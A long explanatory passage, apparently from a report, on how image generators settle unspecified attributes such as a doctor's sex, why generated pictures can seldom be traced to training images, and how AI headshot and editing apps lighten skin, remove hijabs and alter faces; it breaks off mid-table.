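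The team scored each prediction by dividing the area shared by the predicted and actual regions by the total area they covered together. A perfect match scores 1. At the first step, predictions from features in the middle of the network scored about 0.26, which means that two regions of equal size would each overlap the other by roughly 41%. These predictions were crude, but the model's estimate of the clean picture showed nothing recognizable at that point. (*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), however, reports that such first-step estimates already capture the layout and main colours.) By the middle step, the predictions had nearly stopped improving.

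To see what was still changeable, the researchers altered the features during the run:

| Part of the run | Trying to move an object | Trying to change the style |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% | The object moved to the chosen quarter of the picture | The layout changed, but the style didn't take hold |
| Next 40% | The object stayed put, with some distortion | The style changed and the layout survived |
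| Last 20% | Only small local details changed | Only minor textures changed |

In one middle-stage attempt, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left. The layout was already fixed but the objects in it could still change, so the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into a second book.

These results come from one fairly old model. Tinaz and colleagues expect newer designs to behave similarly, but they didn't test any. They also note that Stable Diffusion's network has shortcuts that let information bypass the altered features, so even when one edit fails, another might work.

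For the doctor's sex, *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide. The researchers left the activations alone and switched the prompt partway through a run, for example from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person". A separate vision model then judged whether the finished picture showed an old person. By varying the time of the switch, they could find the point after which the new word came too late to take effect. They tested about 800 concept descriptions on five models, with 100 seeds each, and excluded seeds that produced the concept when the prompt didn't mention it.

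The models fixed style, weather, season and colour early in the run, age and gender around the middle, and accessories such as glasses later. On Stable Diffusion XL, a new prompt introduced 59% of the way through still had a 50% chance of adding an accessory. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a form of flow matching, the chance was 50% at 47% of the way through. The flow-matching models generally fixed details sooner.

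Words that created an unusual combination also had to be added earlier in the generation process. "Female" had to be added earlier for a football player than for a cashier, while "male" had to be added earlier for the cashier. If doctors follow the same pattern, "woman" would have to be added earlier in a model that strongly associates doctors with men.

The two studies seem to disagree about style, which became fixed early in one and was easiest to change midway in the other. The difference in methods probably explains this. A late change of prompt has to overcome what the network has already drawn, whereas Tinaz and colleagues directly adjusted a feature, such as one for a cartoon look. Prompt switching also shows only how late a new word can override the model's choice, and the picture may have been tending towards a man for many steps before that.

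### Looking for the place where the choice happens

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied details that the prompt leaves open. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts such as "a photo of a person" and had a separate classifier label each image as a man or a woman. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict that label from the activations at each layer.

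The probes did best after the self-attention layers, in which regions of the picture exchange information. They did worse after the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt, as one would expect when the prompt doesn't mention the person's sex. The researchers infer that the choice starts in the noise, and that self-attention then brings scattered hints, such as hairstyle and lipstick, into agreement.

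They tested this by steering, or changing activations to push pictures towards a chosen attribute. They then measured how far the mix of men and women in the pictures was from a target mix. Steering after self-attention layers cut this distance from 0.564 to 0.085, while steering after the matching cross-attention layers cut it only to 0.365. If the target was an even split, the drop to 0.085 means the mix went from roughly 90:10 to 56:44.

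The model's choice appears to be spread over much of the network rather than made in one place, though some layers clearly matter more than others. With the prompt "a photo of the USA president" on Stable Diffusion XL, steering the 20 self-attention layers whose probes performed best turned 83% of the pictures into pictures of Barack Obama. Steering 20 random layers did so for 51%.

Zaleska and colleagues found a complication for the test described earlier, which compares activations for "a doctor" with those for "a woman doctor". They trained probes to distinguish women the model had produced by default from women the prompt had requested. The probes were right 70.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and 62% of the time for men. The model apparently produces default and requested women in somewhat different ways, so an explanation of one may not fully apply to the other. The difference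 may be small in practice, since steering based on requested examples corrected the gender balance about as well as steering based on default ones.

### Three questions in one

The question "Why is the doctor a man?" can be about computation, data or people, and full access to the model's weights helps answer each to a different degree.

A person may want to know which computation produced the figure in a picture. A saved record of the run contains the whole answer but is too long to understand. Experiments like Zaleska's provide parts of a shorter answer, such as which layers matter most, and better tools may provide more. Answering this question requires access to the weights, and that access may one day be enough.

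Someone else may want to know which data taught the model to draw doctors this way. The weights left after training include no list of the photographs that shaped them. A researcher can show that a model associates doctors with men and still not know whether the cause was a stock-photo library, a medical drama or a filter that removed half the pictures of women.

The question may also be which human choice allowed the result. People chose where to collect pictures, how to caption them, which imbalances to correct and how strong the default guidance should be. The default may come with the published model, but the reasons for it are in documents and people's memories. A company could answer this question today, even if nobody ever works out what the activations mean.

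The FLUX.2 result shows what researchers can and cannot learn from a model's weights alone. Kim and colleagues could run the model, find its female-leaning baseline and show that changing the baseline reduced the tilt towards men. They then wanted to know why the baseline leaned female when image collections from the web reportedly lean male, and suspected that the developers had rebalanced the training data or the training objective. If so, an effort to include more women may have led to more men at the guidance strengths people actually use. But the researchers could not check, because the developers had published neither the data nor the training recipe.

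## Why a picture can seldom be traced to its training images

If the makers of FLUX.2 had published their training data, Kim and colleagues could have counted the women in it, but they still couldn't have named the photographs behind any particular picture. Because of the way training uses images, most generated pictures have no list of sources, not even a private one. People often mistake an image generator for a collage machine, which would have such a list because it would take a white coat from one photograph and a corridor from another.

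### How the influence of one photograph spreads

Suppose a training collection includes a photograph of a surgeon. Each time the training program uses the photograph, it can adjust nearly every weight in the model. Training on later images changes the same weights, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one. The finished model file doesn't record how much of each weight came from the surgeon's photograph and how much came from other images.

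The model also doesn't have room to store the training images separately. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) examined in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had 890 million weights and, by their count, 160 million training images. That is between five and six weights per image, while a colour picture 512 pixels square consists of 786,432 numbers, so for the most part the weights can hold only patterns that many images share.

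A single training photograph may matter little to the picture a model generates. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity photographs and started both from the same noise. The models drew nearly identical faces, which didn't resemble the photographs in either set. Because the sets had no photographs in common, no single photograph can have been necessary for the face both models drew. With sets of 100 or fewer, each model instead reproduced its own training photographs.

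The length of training matters too. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), two models trained on 2,048 faces each also drew nearly identical pictures at first, but they produced steadily more copies of training images as training continued. Researchers have proposed several reasons why practical models mostly avoid copying, including limited capacity and network design. How these reasons interact remains unclear, according to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026).

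### When a near copy comes out

A model has memorized a training image if it can reproduce that image almost exactly. To look for memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most near duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in all. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a copy and compared it with the training data.

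Researchers confirmed 94 copies of training images by a strict measure of pixel distance and counted 109 after checking by eye. That is about 3 copies per 10,000 training images tried, even though the researchers had picked the images most likely to be copied. One copy was an almost unchanged portrait, generated from a prompt containing only the sitter's name, Ann Graham Lotz. Google's Imagen reproduced a larger share, 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. It also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images, each of which appeared only once in its training data.

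Developers have since started removing near duplicates before training. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, reports that this cut potentially memorized images fivefold in test models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes exact copying as much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. It distinguishes exact copying from template memorization, in which a model repeats a composition but varies some details.

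Traces of a training image can be hard to recognize. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 that no longer reproduced a known template in full but still showed a person in a recognizable pose. The researchers could match it to its source only because they had already found the template in Stable Diffusion 1.4. So a failed attempt to extract an image doesn't prove that the model retained nothing of it.

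Autoregressive models may copy training images more readily than diffusion models do. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) recovered 698 training images from a model called VAR-d30, but only 5 from MAR-H, which includes a diffusion component. Their attack supplies part of each image as tokens and lets the model complete it, so it works only for someone who already has part of the image.

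### The ideal test

Most pictures aren't copies, so tracing them takes more than a side-by-side comparison. Training-data attribution means estimating which training images most influenced a given output. Ideally, a researcher would remove one image, retrain the model from scratch, and use the same prompt and seed to see whether the picture changes. In slightly simplified form, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, write the effect of image $i$ as

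$$\Delta_i = V(\text{model trained without image } i) - V(\text{model trained on all images})$$

Here $V$ is a score for how a model handles the picture in question, such as its error in estimating the noise in a noisy version of it. If removing the photograph of the Lyon surgeon from the training set noticeably increases the error on the picture of the corridor doctor, the photograph mattered. If the error stays the same, the photograph made no difference on its own.

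A complete test would require retraining the model once for every training image. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training a single large diffusion model in the millions of dollars. Even at $1 million each, 160 million retrainings would cost $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) tested how a picture from a small model would change if a training image were removed, without retraining. They typically trained 22 diffusion models on overlapping parts of the data and averaged their noise estimates. Each training image went to a different combination of models. To remove an image's influence, they dropped every model that had trained on it and generated the picture again with the rest. As training sets grew from a few hundred images to tens of thousands, removing any one image changed the pictures less and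 less. The researchers could not attribute some pictures to any single training image.

Even removing many training images can have little effect on a picture. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed a random 40% of a training set and retrained the model from scratch. The same seeds still gave strikingly similar pictures. This stability helps researchers test attribution methods, because if a picture changes after they remove a chosen set of images, retraining alone probably isn't the reason.

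### Why a lookalike may not be the source

Suppose a training collection contains two near-identical photographs of a doctor in a corridor, one from a hospital's website and one, slightly cropped, from a conference page, and the generator produces a near copy of them. If someone removes the hospital's version and retrains the model, it still produces the copy because it can learn the same thing from the conference version. The same happens if only the conference version is removed. Each photograph therefore has zero effect in the ideal test, even though removing both would change the picture.

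Finding a lookalike in the training data therefore doesn't prove that it made a difference by itself. The model may also have used a photograph whose individual effect is zero. Adding up individual effects doesn't help, because two images with no effect on their own add up to zero even if they matter together. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) cites interactions between images as one reason to measure the effect of a whole group, such as an artistic style, by removing it all at once.

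Resemblance can mislead even without duplicates, since thousands of unrelated photographs show a man in a white coat. Dai and Gifford tested how well resemblance indicates influence on sets of 384 small images, leaving out one image at a time and retraining. For every generated picture, they listed the eight training images closest to it in pixel values and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 283 of 1,024 pictures, against about 159 expected by chance, so resemblance was a weak clue to influence in these tests.

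### Three ways to estimate influence

**Similarity search** needs only the generated picture and the training images. It uses a network such as CLIP or DINO to compare the picture with every training image. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches instead, also without access to the model. Both methods rank training images by resemblance, which may not match their influence on the picture. But search is very fast. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), searching about 100,000 images with DINO took 12 milliseconds, while generating the picture took 21.5 seconds.

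**Gradient-based scores** require the model's weights, the generated picture, and the training images with their captions. A gradient lists, for each weight, how quickly the error on an image would rise if that weight increased slightly. To compute the scores, a program compares the generated picture's gradient with that of each training image.

Imagine a model with only two weights. The gradient is (2, 1) for the generated doctor, (1, 0.5) for the Lyon surgeon and (−1, 2) for a photograph of a boat. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives

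$$\text{surgeon: } 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.5 \qquad \text{boat: } 2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = 0$$

A small adjustment that reduces the error on the surgeon also reduces it on the generated doctor, while one for the boat makes almost no difference. The full formula, called an influence function, adds a correction:

$$\text{influence}_i = g_V^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

- $g_i$ is the gradient for training image $i$.
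- $g_V$ is the gradient for the generated picture.
- $H$ is a table that describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. Multiplying $g_i$ by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, estimates how much the weights would shift if image $i$ counted for more or less in training.

The output is a score for every training image. The main difficulty is $H$, a table with a row and a column for every weight. For 890 million weights, that is almost 800 quadrillion entries. Practical methods simplify the table and often compress the gradients, which can make the scores less accurate. Storage remains a problem even then. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one method needed 290 gigabytes for a 19-gigabyte training set.

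The formula also assumes that removing an image changes the weights only slightly. Most versions predict a change in the model's error, but a change in error doesn't necessarily mean a change in the picture, as Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. Their method, TID, instead estimates how the model's denoising would change around the generated picture.

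**Unlearning** reverses the ideal test by making a model worse at the generated picture, then checking which training images it has also become worse at. MUCS, a method by Serrà and colleagues, requires the model, its training set and the generated picture. It continues training a copy of the model on the training set while raising the copy's error on the generated picture, and stops when that error is nearly as high as an untrained model's. It then measures the errors of the original and the copy on every training image, using identical noise, and ranks the images by the relative increase in error.

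Unlearning the generated picture once replaces millions of retrainings, but the program still has to check every training image. Wang and colleagues measured 2.28 hours per generated picture for an earlier method called AbU. They sped this up by training a similarity search to imitate an improved version, AbU+, but the search also reproduces AbU+'s mistakes. These methods assume that unlearning the picture and checking the effect on training images can stand in for removing those images and checking the effect on the picture. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this reversed test doesn't establish cause, although earlier experiments found that effects in the two directions correlate.

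### How accurate the estimates are

To evaluate a method, researchers remove the training images it ranks highest, retrain the model, and generate the pictures again from the same seeds. Serrà and colleagues did this for 20 pictures at a time. They removed the top 2% of training images for each picture, or up to 40% of the training set, and compared the resulting changes with those from removing the same number of images at random. Liu and colleagues later followed the same procedure.

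The table gives both teams' results for small text-to-image diffusion models trained on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Each score is the chance that removing the training images a method picks changes a picture more than removing random ones changes another picture, averaged over four measures of similarity. A score of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Type | Serrà and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
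|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Similarity search | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| DINO | Similarity search | 0.720 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | Gradients | 0.713 | 0.711 |
| DAS | Gradients | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| TID | Gradients | not tested | 0.783 |
| AbU | Unlearning | 0.531 | not tested |
| MUCS | Unlearning | 0.757 | 0.738 |
| TIDE | Fast search trained to imitate TID | not tested | 0.748 |

Each team's new method came first in its own test, but its lead over plain similarity search was modest. DINO search beat TID by 0.811 to 0.788 on one of the four measures, which uses CLIP to compare the content of pictures. The tests also removed thousands of images together, so a good score doesn't show that a method can identify one influential photograph.

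AbU did little better than random here, but its inventors, Wang and colleagues, got much better results. When they removed the 4,000 images that AbU+ ranked highest for a picture, the new picture's CLIP similarity to the original was 0.580, compared with 0.627 after removing images chosen by DINO and 0.785 after removing random ones. Serrà and colleagues had rebuilt AbU themselves and tuned it on a different dataset, which may explain part of the gap. They also found that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top-ranked images, so an artist could get mostly different lists of sources from different methods.

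There is less evidence for large models. Wang and colleagues applied their fast search to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but retraining the model wasn't feasible. They checked only whether the search reproduced AbU+'s ranking of 100,000 preselected images per picture, and this test doesn't show whether AbU+'s ranking was right.

Murata and colleagues made retraining practical by tracing pictures to styles instead of single images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on 60 artistic styles from the UnlearnCanvas dataset, then repeated this training 16 times, leaving out a different style each time. For 320 generated pictures, they measured how often each method and retraining identified the same style as the most influential of the 16. Their method, GUDA, which unlearns a whole style, agreed with retraining most often, for 45.6% of the pictures. CLIP search agreed for 33.8% and AbU for 4.7%, while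 guessing would agree for about 6%.

A single score also doesn't show what a training image contributed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one training image may have influenced the dog in a generated watercolour, and another the watercolour style. Their method, CADT, tries to separate these effects by comparing the model's activations with and without the relevant attribute. In a test with simple coloured shapes, the training image it ranked first had the right shape or colour about 91% of the time. Explaining the corridor doctor's sex would require separating effects in this way in a far larger model.

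### What artists and people in photographs can find out

If the training dataset is open, an artist can usually find out whether it includes her work. *Unmaking AI Imagemaking* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) contrasts Stable Diffusion, whose data outsiders can examine, with closed services such as DALL-E and Midjourney. The LAION collections used for Stable Diffusion list web addresses and captions, so she can search for her name or website. With an image index, she can also submit a painting and look for close matches. In 2022, the company Spawning launched Have I Been Trained?, a website that offered such searches to the public. People in photographs have reason to look too. Nasr and colleagues note that LAION contains patients' medical images that were never meant to be public.

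A match doesn't prove that a particular model trained on the image, because developers filter collections first. Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained on only a deduplicated part of LAION-5B. An expert with the weights and data can't tell the artist for certain whether her painting influenced a certain picture, and can only give her an uncertain ranking of training images by estimated influence. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to payment.

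If the provider hasn't disclosed its training data, an artist may be unable to tell whether her work is in it. She can enter her titles and captions as prompts and look for near copies. This sometimes works on closed systems, and *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports extracting copies from Midjourney. A near copy of a distinctive painting is strong evidence that the model trained on that painting or a duplicate of it. She learns very little from finding no copy, because models never reproduce most of their training images.

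Membership inference relies on subtler evidence: models tend to make smaller errors on images they trained on. A tester compares the model's error on a particular painting with its errors on images it hasn't seen. This works poorly for single images on large diffusion models. Kowalczuk and colleagues set their tests to wrongly flag 1% of unseen images. At that setting, comparable tests detected 6.38% of the training images for diffusion models and up to 94.57% for autoregressive models.

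Testing a set of images together is more reliable than testing one. The tests needed as few as 4 images for autoregressive models, but at least 200 for diffusion models. The tester also needs similar images that the model certainly didn't train on. A professional photographer might have 200 published pictures and enough unpublished ones from the same shoots, but a holidaymaker with a dozen photographs online would not. These tests also rely on numbers from inside the model, which consumer apps don't show. For a closed app, both the photographer and the holidaymaker would have to ask the company to search its records, or rely on whatever summary of the training data the law requires it to publish.

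## What happens when the system redraws a real person

Image generators also receive photographs after training, when people upload them. Suppose the clinic manager needs a portrait for the staff page, so she uploads a selfie to a headshot app and asks for a professional version. She has brown skin, glasses and a small scar through one eyebrow. The headshot shows a similar but younger-looking woman with lighter skin and no scar.

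Older photo software would have brightened the pixels she supplied. An AI generator makes a new picture using the selfie as guidance, so it has to redraw the scar, the skin and the shape of her nose. Anything the guidance doesn't specify becomes an open detail, as the doctor's sex was.

### Ways to feed in a photograph

The simplest method skips the beginning of the denoising run. The program mixes noise into the selfie, as it did with the training images, and the model then removes the noise, guided by the prompt "professional headshot". How much of her likeness remains depends on where the run starts. With the noise settings that Ho and colleagues used, starting at step 200 of 1,000 multiplies the selfie by about 0.81 and the noise by 0.58. At step 500 the multipliers are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 700 the multiplier for the selfie is only 0.08.

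Noise hides fine detail first, so the scar disappears long before the outline of her head. Starting near the middle may also let her age change, because Sammani and colleagues found that a new prompt could still alter a person's age at about that point. Image tools often give users only a slider called "strength" to control this, and a headshot app may not show even that.

Another method sends the selfie through a face-recognition network, which reduces the face to a list of numbers, often 512 of them. A small add-on network feeds this list to the image model alongside the prompt. Some versions of IP-Adapter work this way. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) mentions IP-Adapter as a way to transfer a face from one photo to another.

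Engineers train face-recognition networks to give the same person similar numbers in sunlight or lamplight, at thirty or forty, with or without a hat. The numbers therefore contain little information about the person's exact skin tone or age, and may contain none about headwear. The image model fills in these details from the prompt and from patterns it learned in training.

Apps that ask for ten or twenty selfies are probably fine-tuning, which means training the model further on those pictures. Google's DreamBooth technique ties the person's face to a rare word, which the app can then use in prompts. A cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each table of weights $W$ as it is and learns a small correction:

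$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. If $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, the program has only 16,000 numbers to learn. That is often enough for a recognizable face, but the result is sensitive to how long fine-tuning runs. Bariach and colleagues note that models trained on many different people often produce average or indistinct faces. If fine-tuning stops too early, her face will stay close to that average. If it goes on too long, the model starts to copy the selfies, including the yellow kitchen light. A scar that is sharp in only two of twelve selfies may barely affect the weights.

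Many newer editors process the photograph and the instruction together. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Qwen-Image-Edit sends the photo through a vision-language model that captures its meaning and a compression network that keeps its appearance. Step1X-Edit passes the photo and instruction through a similar language model, then condenses the result before a diffusion model draws the picture. An autoregressive model turns the photo into a sequence of image tokens and uses them to predict new ones. A path that captures meaning may retain "a woman with glasses" but lose the exact width of her nose. Compression can smooth away a scar that covers only a few pixels.

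Inpainting is safer for some edits. The user or the app marks a region, and the model generates new content only there. If the app then restores the original pixels everywhere else, a new jacket can't change the manager's eyebrows. But many instruction-based editors redraw the whole picture, and she can't tell from her headshot which method her app used, because any of them could have lost the scar.

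### What a face-matching score overlooks

An app can check likeness automatically by comparing face codes, the lists of numbers a recognition network produces from faces. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) did this for edited celebrity photographs in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*. They measured the cosine similarity between each edited face's code and the codes for several reference photos of the same celebrity, and used the highest value as the score.

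Each photo went through four edits in a row, and the researchers averaged the losses:

$$\text{Drop} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0} \times 100\%$$

Here $S_0$ is the score before editing and $S_k$ is the score after edit $k$. If a photo starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, the average drop is about 24% of the starting score. The score measures similarity between two lists of numbers, and nobody has shown that a 24% drop means 76% of the person's identity survived, although the paper uses language like that.

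The researchers also checked whether glasses or hats affected the score, and found it similar with and without them. That suited their purpose, but it suggests the score may also barely change when an edit removes someone's hijab, which the team didn't test. The score may miss changes to skin and age too. On unedited photographs, it showed no bias by gender, age or skin tone, so it is fair to compare groups with it. That doesn't mean it would fall if an editor made one woman's skin two shades lighter, since a network that still recognizes her under a bright lamp could easily recognize her in a lightened portrait.

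### Headshots that changed the sitter

Complaints about AI image generators changing people's appearance go back to the first popular products. In late 2022, the app Lensa sold sets of avatars based on customers' selfies, and some women complained that theirs were sexualized. In summer 2023, Rona Wang, an Asian student at MIT, asked Playground AI for a professional headshot. It gave her lighter skin and blue eyes, according to the OECD's *AI Image Generator Alters Asian Student's Race in Headshot, Exposing Racial Bias*.

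Wang's headshot was a single case, but a larger test was under way that same July. In *Racial Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Yang (2024) put stock photographs of White, Black and East Asian people through the Chinese photo app Meitu, which produced three pictures from each original. The study had a sample size of 1,260 and measured accuracy, meaning whether a person's race and gender carried over into the new picture. The photographs showed one person, two people of the same race or two people of different races. The pairs are a clever addition because they can show whether the app redraws a person differently depending on who is next to them.

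An all-or-nothing measure of race misses smaller changes, though. If Meitu lightened a Black woman's skin but left her recognizably Black, the picture would presumably count as accurate. Yang put the originals, the generated pictures and the coded data in a public archive, so someone could measure skin tone directly.

It is easier to score whether a system keeps a religious garment. Mahwish Moazzam, a legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, uploaded photographs of women wearing the hijab to 25 widely used paid services. In a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (Moazzam, 2026), she reported that 22 of them replaced the whole hijab with hair. The other three were inconsistent and sometimes kept a distorted or partial covering. None of the services offered a way to keep the hijab.

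Practice Source's *AI Headshot Apps Removed Her Hijab*, which reposts a Berkeley Law article, gives a different count, with every app removing the hijab and two giving mixed results. Moazzam's signed letter is the better authority for the numbers, though the two versions differ little in substance. The article adds that she tested the apps over about a year and tried again several months later. Some apps asked users whether to keep accessories such as glasses, but none asked about the hijab. People chose those questions, so this part of the problem doesn't come from the model's opaque weights, and a developer could at least add a question about the hijab quickly.

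The 25 services may not amount to 25 independent tests, because many apps run on another company's model and customers usually have no way to find out whose. If 20 of the services used the same model, the test covered six models at most. Moazzam suggests the consistent results may mean that hijab wearers are missing or rare in the training data. That may be right, but the results would also be consistent if many services shared a model, or if developers commonly added "neatly styled hair" to the prompt.

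### How much current editors change

Seo and colleagues tested three open-weight editors on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They used 20 instructions per portrait, such as to show the person as a senior executive or a cleaner. No instruction mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Two AI models compared each of the 5,040 results with its original and scored the changes from 1 to 5.

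The edits lightened skin in 62% to 71% of portraits, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of the edits of White people.

Human raters saw only about a third as much skin lightening as the AI judges did, so the headline rates may well overstate what a person would notice. People rated 500 of the same pictures, with three raters for each, on a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin. The human averages for the three editors ran from 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI judges' averages ran from 3.46 to 3.64. The human scores still differed significantly by race.

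Scene lighting may account for some of the change. An editor that puts someone in a bright office will probably brighten the face too, which would help explain why nearly half of the White portraits came out lighter. Lighting doesn't explain the gap between groups as easily. However, the test used only 12 source portraits per racial group, and Seo and colleagues present their rates as results of a controlled test, not as estimates for the general public.

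As a remedy, they added a description of the person's visible features, including skin tone, nose, lips and hair, before each instruction. With FLUX.2, race-change scores fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These falls seem too large given the paper's other figures. FLUX.2's average race-change score was 1.62 and the lowest possible score is 1, so with groups of equal size the average fall can't exceed 0.62, yet the seven reported falls average 0.87. Perhaps they come from a subset of worse cases. It is believable that the descriptions reduced race changes, but I would not rely on the exact figures.

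 The descriptions also had a cost, since the editors carried out the requested changes less fully when they were present.

Nair and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with six editors and about a million images. They asked for four successive changes to each photo, involving hair, accessories and head position. For most of the editors, the face-matching score dropped by 22% to 33% on average. Turning the head usually lowered it the most. The score dropped by more than 80% for FLUX.1-dev, which its makers optimized for generating pictures rather than editing them.

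The team also counted changes nobody had asked for, such as straight hair after a request for a bob cut. The table shows the number of these changes per 100 instructions in sessions that mixed different kinds of edit. CelebA and CelebSET are collections of celebrity photographs, and only CelebSET has labels for skin tone.

| Editor | Men (CelebA) | Women (CelebA) | Dark-skinned men (CelebSET) | Next-highest group (CelebSET) |
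|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 21.9 | 14.2 | 39.0 | 21.5 (light-skinned men) |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | 28.3 | 18.5 | 41.4 | 24.3 (light-skinned men) |
| Bagel-Edit | 26.9 | 16.3 | 42.8 | 29.1 (light-skinned men) |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | not tested | not tested | 46.4 | 35.0 (dark-skinned women) |
| Qwen-Edit | 33.3 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 31.6 (light-skinned men) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 84.4 | 50.0 | 101.3 | 81.1 (light-skinned men) |

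Dark-skinned men fared worst with every editor. The editors also tended to make more unrequested changes to older faces than to younger ones. Part of the gap between men and women may come from the choice of attributes, because two of the eight that the researchers tracked were beards and moustaches, which gave the editors more to get wrong on men's faces. That can't explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men. But the CelebSET photographs show only 16 dark-skinned men, and the AI model's attribute labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time.

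Identity loss followed a different pattern. Qwen-Edit preserved women's faces less well than men's in every CelebSET test, while FLUX.1-dev did worse on people with darker skin. Everyone in the study was a celebrity, and a model trained on hundreds of pictures of an actor may redraw that actor better than someone who isn't famous.

The researchers left makeup, facial expressions and changes to the shape of the face out of the count, partly because these are hard to judge, even though people complain about them. An editor could whiten someone's teeth and smooth her cheeks in every picture without adding to the numbers above.

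### Edits nobody requested

Mischa Anouk Smith, an editor at Marie Claire UK, noticed those same changes in a photo of herself. In *AI Edited My Face Without Asking*, she describes how her boyfriend uploaded the photo to an AI platform and asked it to add a dalmatian. The platform added the dog, but it also gave her a beaming smile, straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. Her boyfriend hadn't noticed the changes to her face. Friends later suggested that she have the AI turn her into Cruella de Vil, and it made her skin even tauter.

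Beauty filters have lightened skin and reshaped faces on social media for years, but people generally know when they have switched one on. Smith's boyfriend knew that he had asked for an AI picture, whereas some Tinder users hadn't asked for anything.

Tinder's Photo Enhance feature automatically edits eligible profile photos and lets users reject the result. The company's help page, *Photo Enhance*, describes a tool for sharpness, brightness and clarity that is "not designed to" change facial features or skin tone. However, *When AI Tries to Improve Us* lists user reports of lighter skin, missing freckles and teeth added to closed-mouth smiles. According to Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos*, a writer for the Australian LGBTQ+ outlet woke up to find that a profile photo now showed waxy skin and a swollen eyelid, with the "Enhanced" button already on. Another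 user, Jeni Rubin, opened the app after a month away and found an edited picture. "Those are not my teeth," she said, as quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*.

Tinder paused the feature in 13 US states and said that it had affected only a small number of users. It also defended the launch with internal testing figures, reported in *When AI Tries to Improve Us*, showing that more than 90% of users who received an enhanced photo kept it and fewer than 0.5% flagged it as inaccurate. These figures are weaker evidence of satisfaction than they seem. They would have counted Smith's boyfriend as satisfied, for example, because a user who never looks at an automatic edit keeps it and can't flag it as inaccurate.

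On its help page, Tinder also promises an automatic check that the enhanced photo "still looks like you", but it doesn't explain how the check works. If the check relies on a face-matching score, it could, for the reasons given above, pass a photo with new teeth and lighter skin. The company's statement about the tool's purpose and the users' complaints could then both be true. A tool designed to fix the lighting can still change a face if it works by generating a new one, as Global Dating Insights notes such tools typically do.

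Users of Reddit and Amazon, as well as Tinder, have complained about photos that AI generated or edited without their consent, according to Foley (2026) in *unwanted AI images are freaking people out*. Meta's Muse Image went further by letting people generate pictures from a stranger's public Instagram account by tagging it, so the person pictured might not even have known that the picture existed. Meta limited the feature to adults with public accounts, then withdrew it within days and admitted on July 10 that it had "missed the mark".

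### Four explanations for one headshot

The clinic manager knows that her headshot exists and can compare it with her original selfie. She wants to know why her skin is lighter in the headshot. At least four causes are plausible, and they can act together.

| Possible cause | How it would lighten her skin | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Most portraits with captions like "professional headshot" showed lighter-skinned people | The training images and captions |
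| Fine-tuning for attractiveness | The builder trained the model further on pictures that raters preferred, and they preferred lighter, smoother skin | The ratings, and the model from before this training |
| A hidden instruction | The app added words such as "flawless skin, bright studio light" to her request | The prompt that reached the image model |
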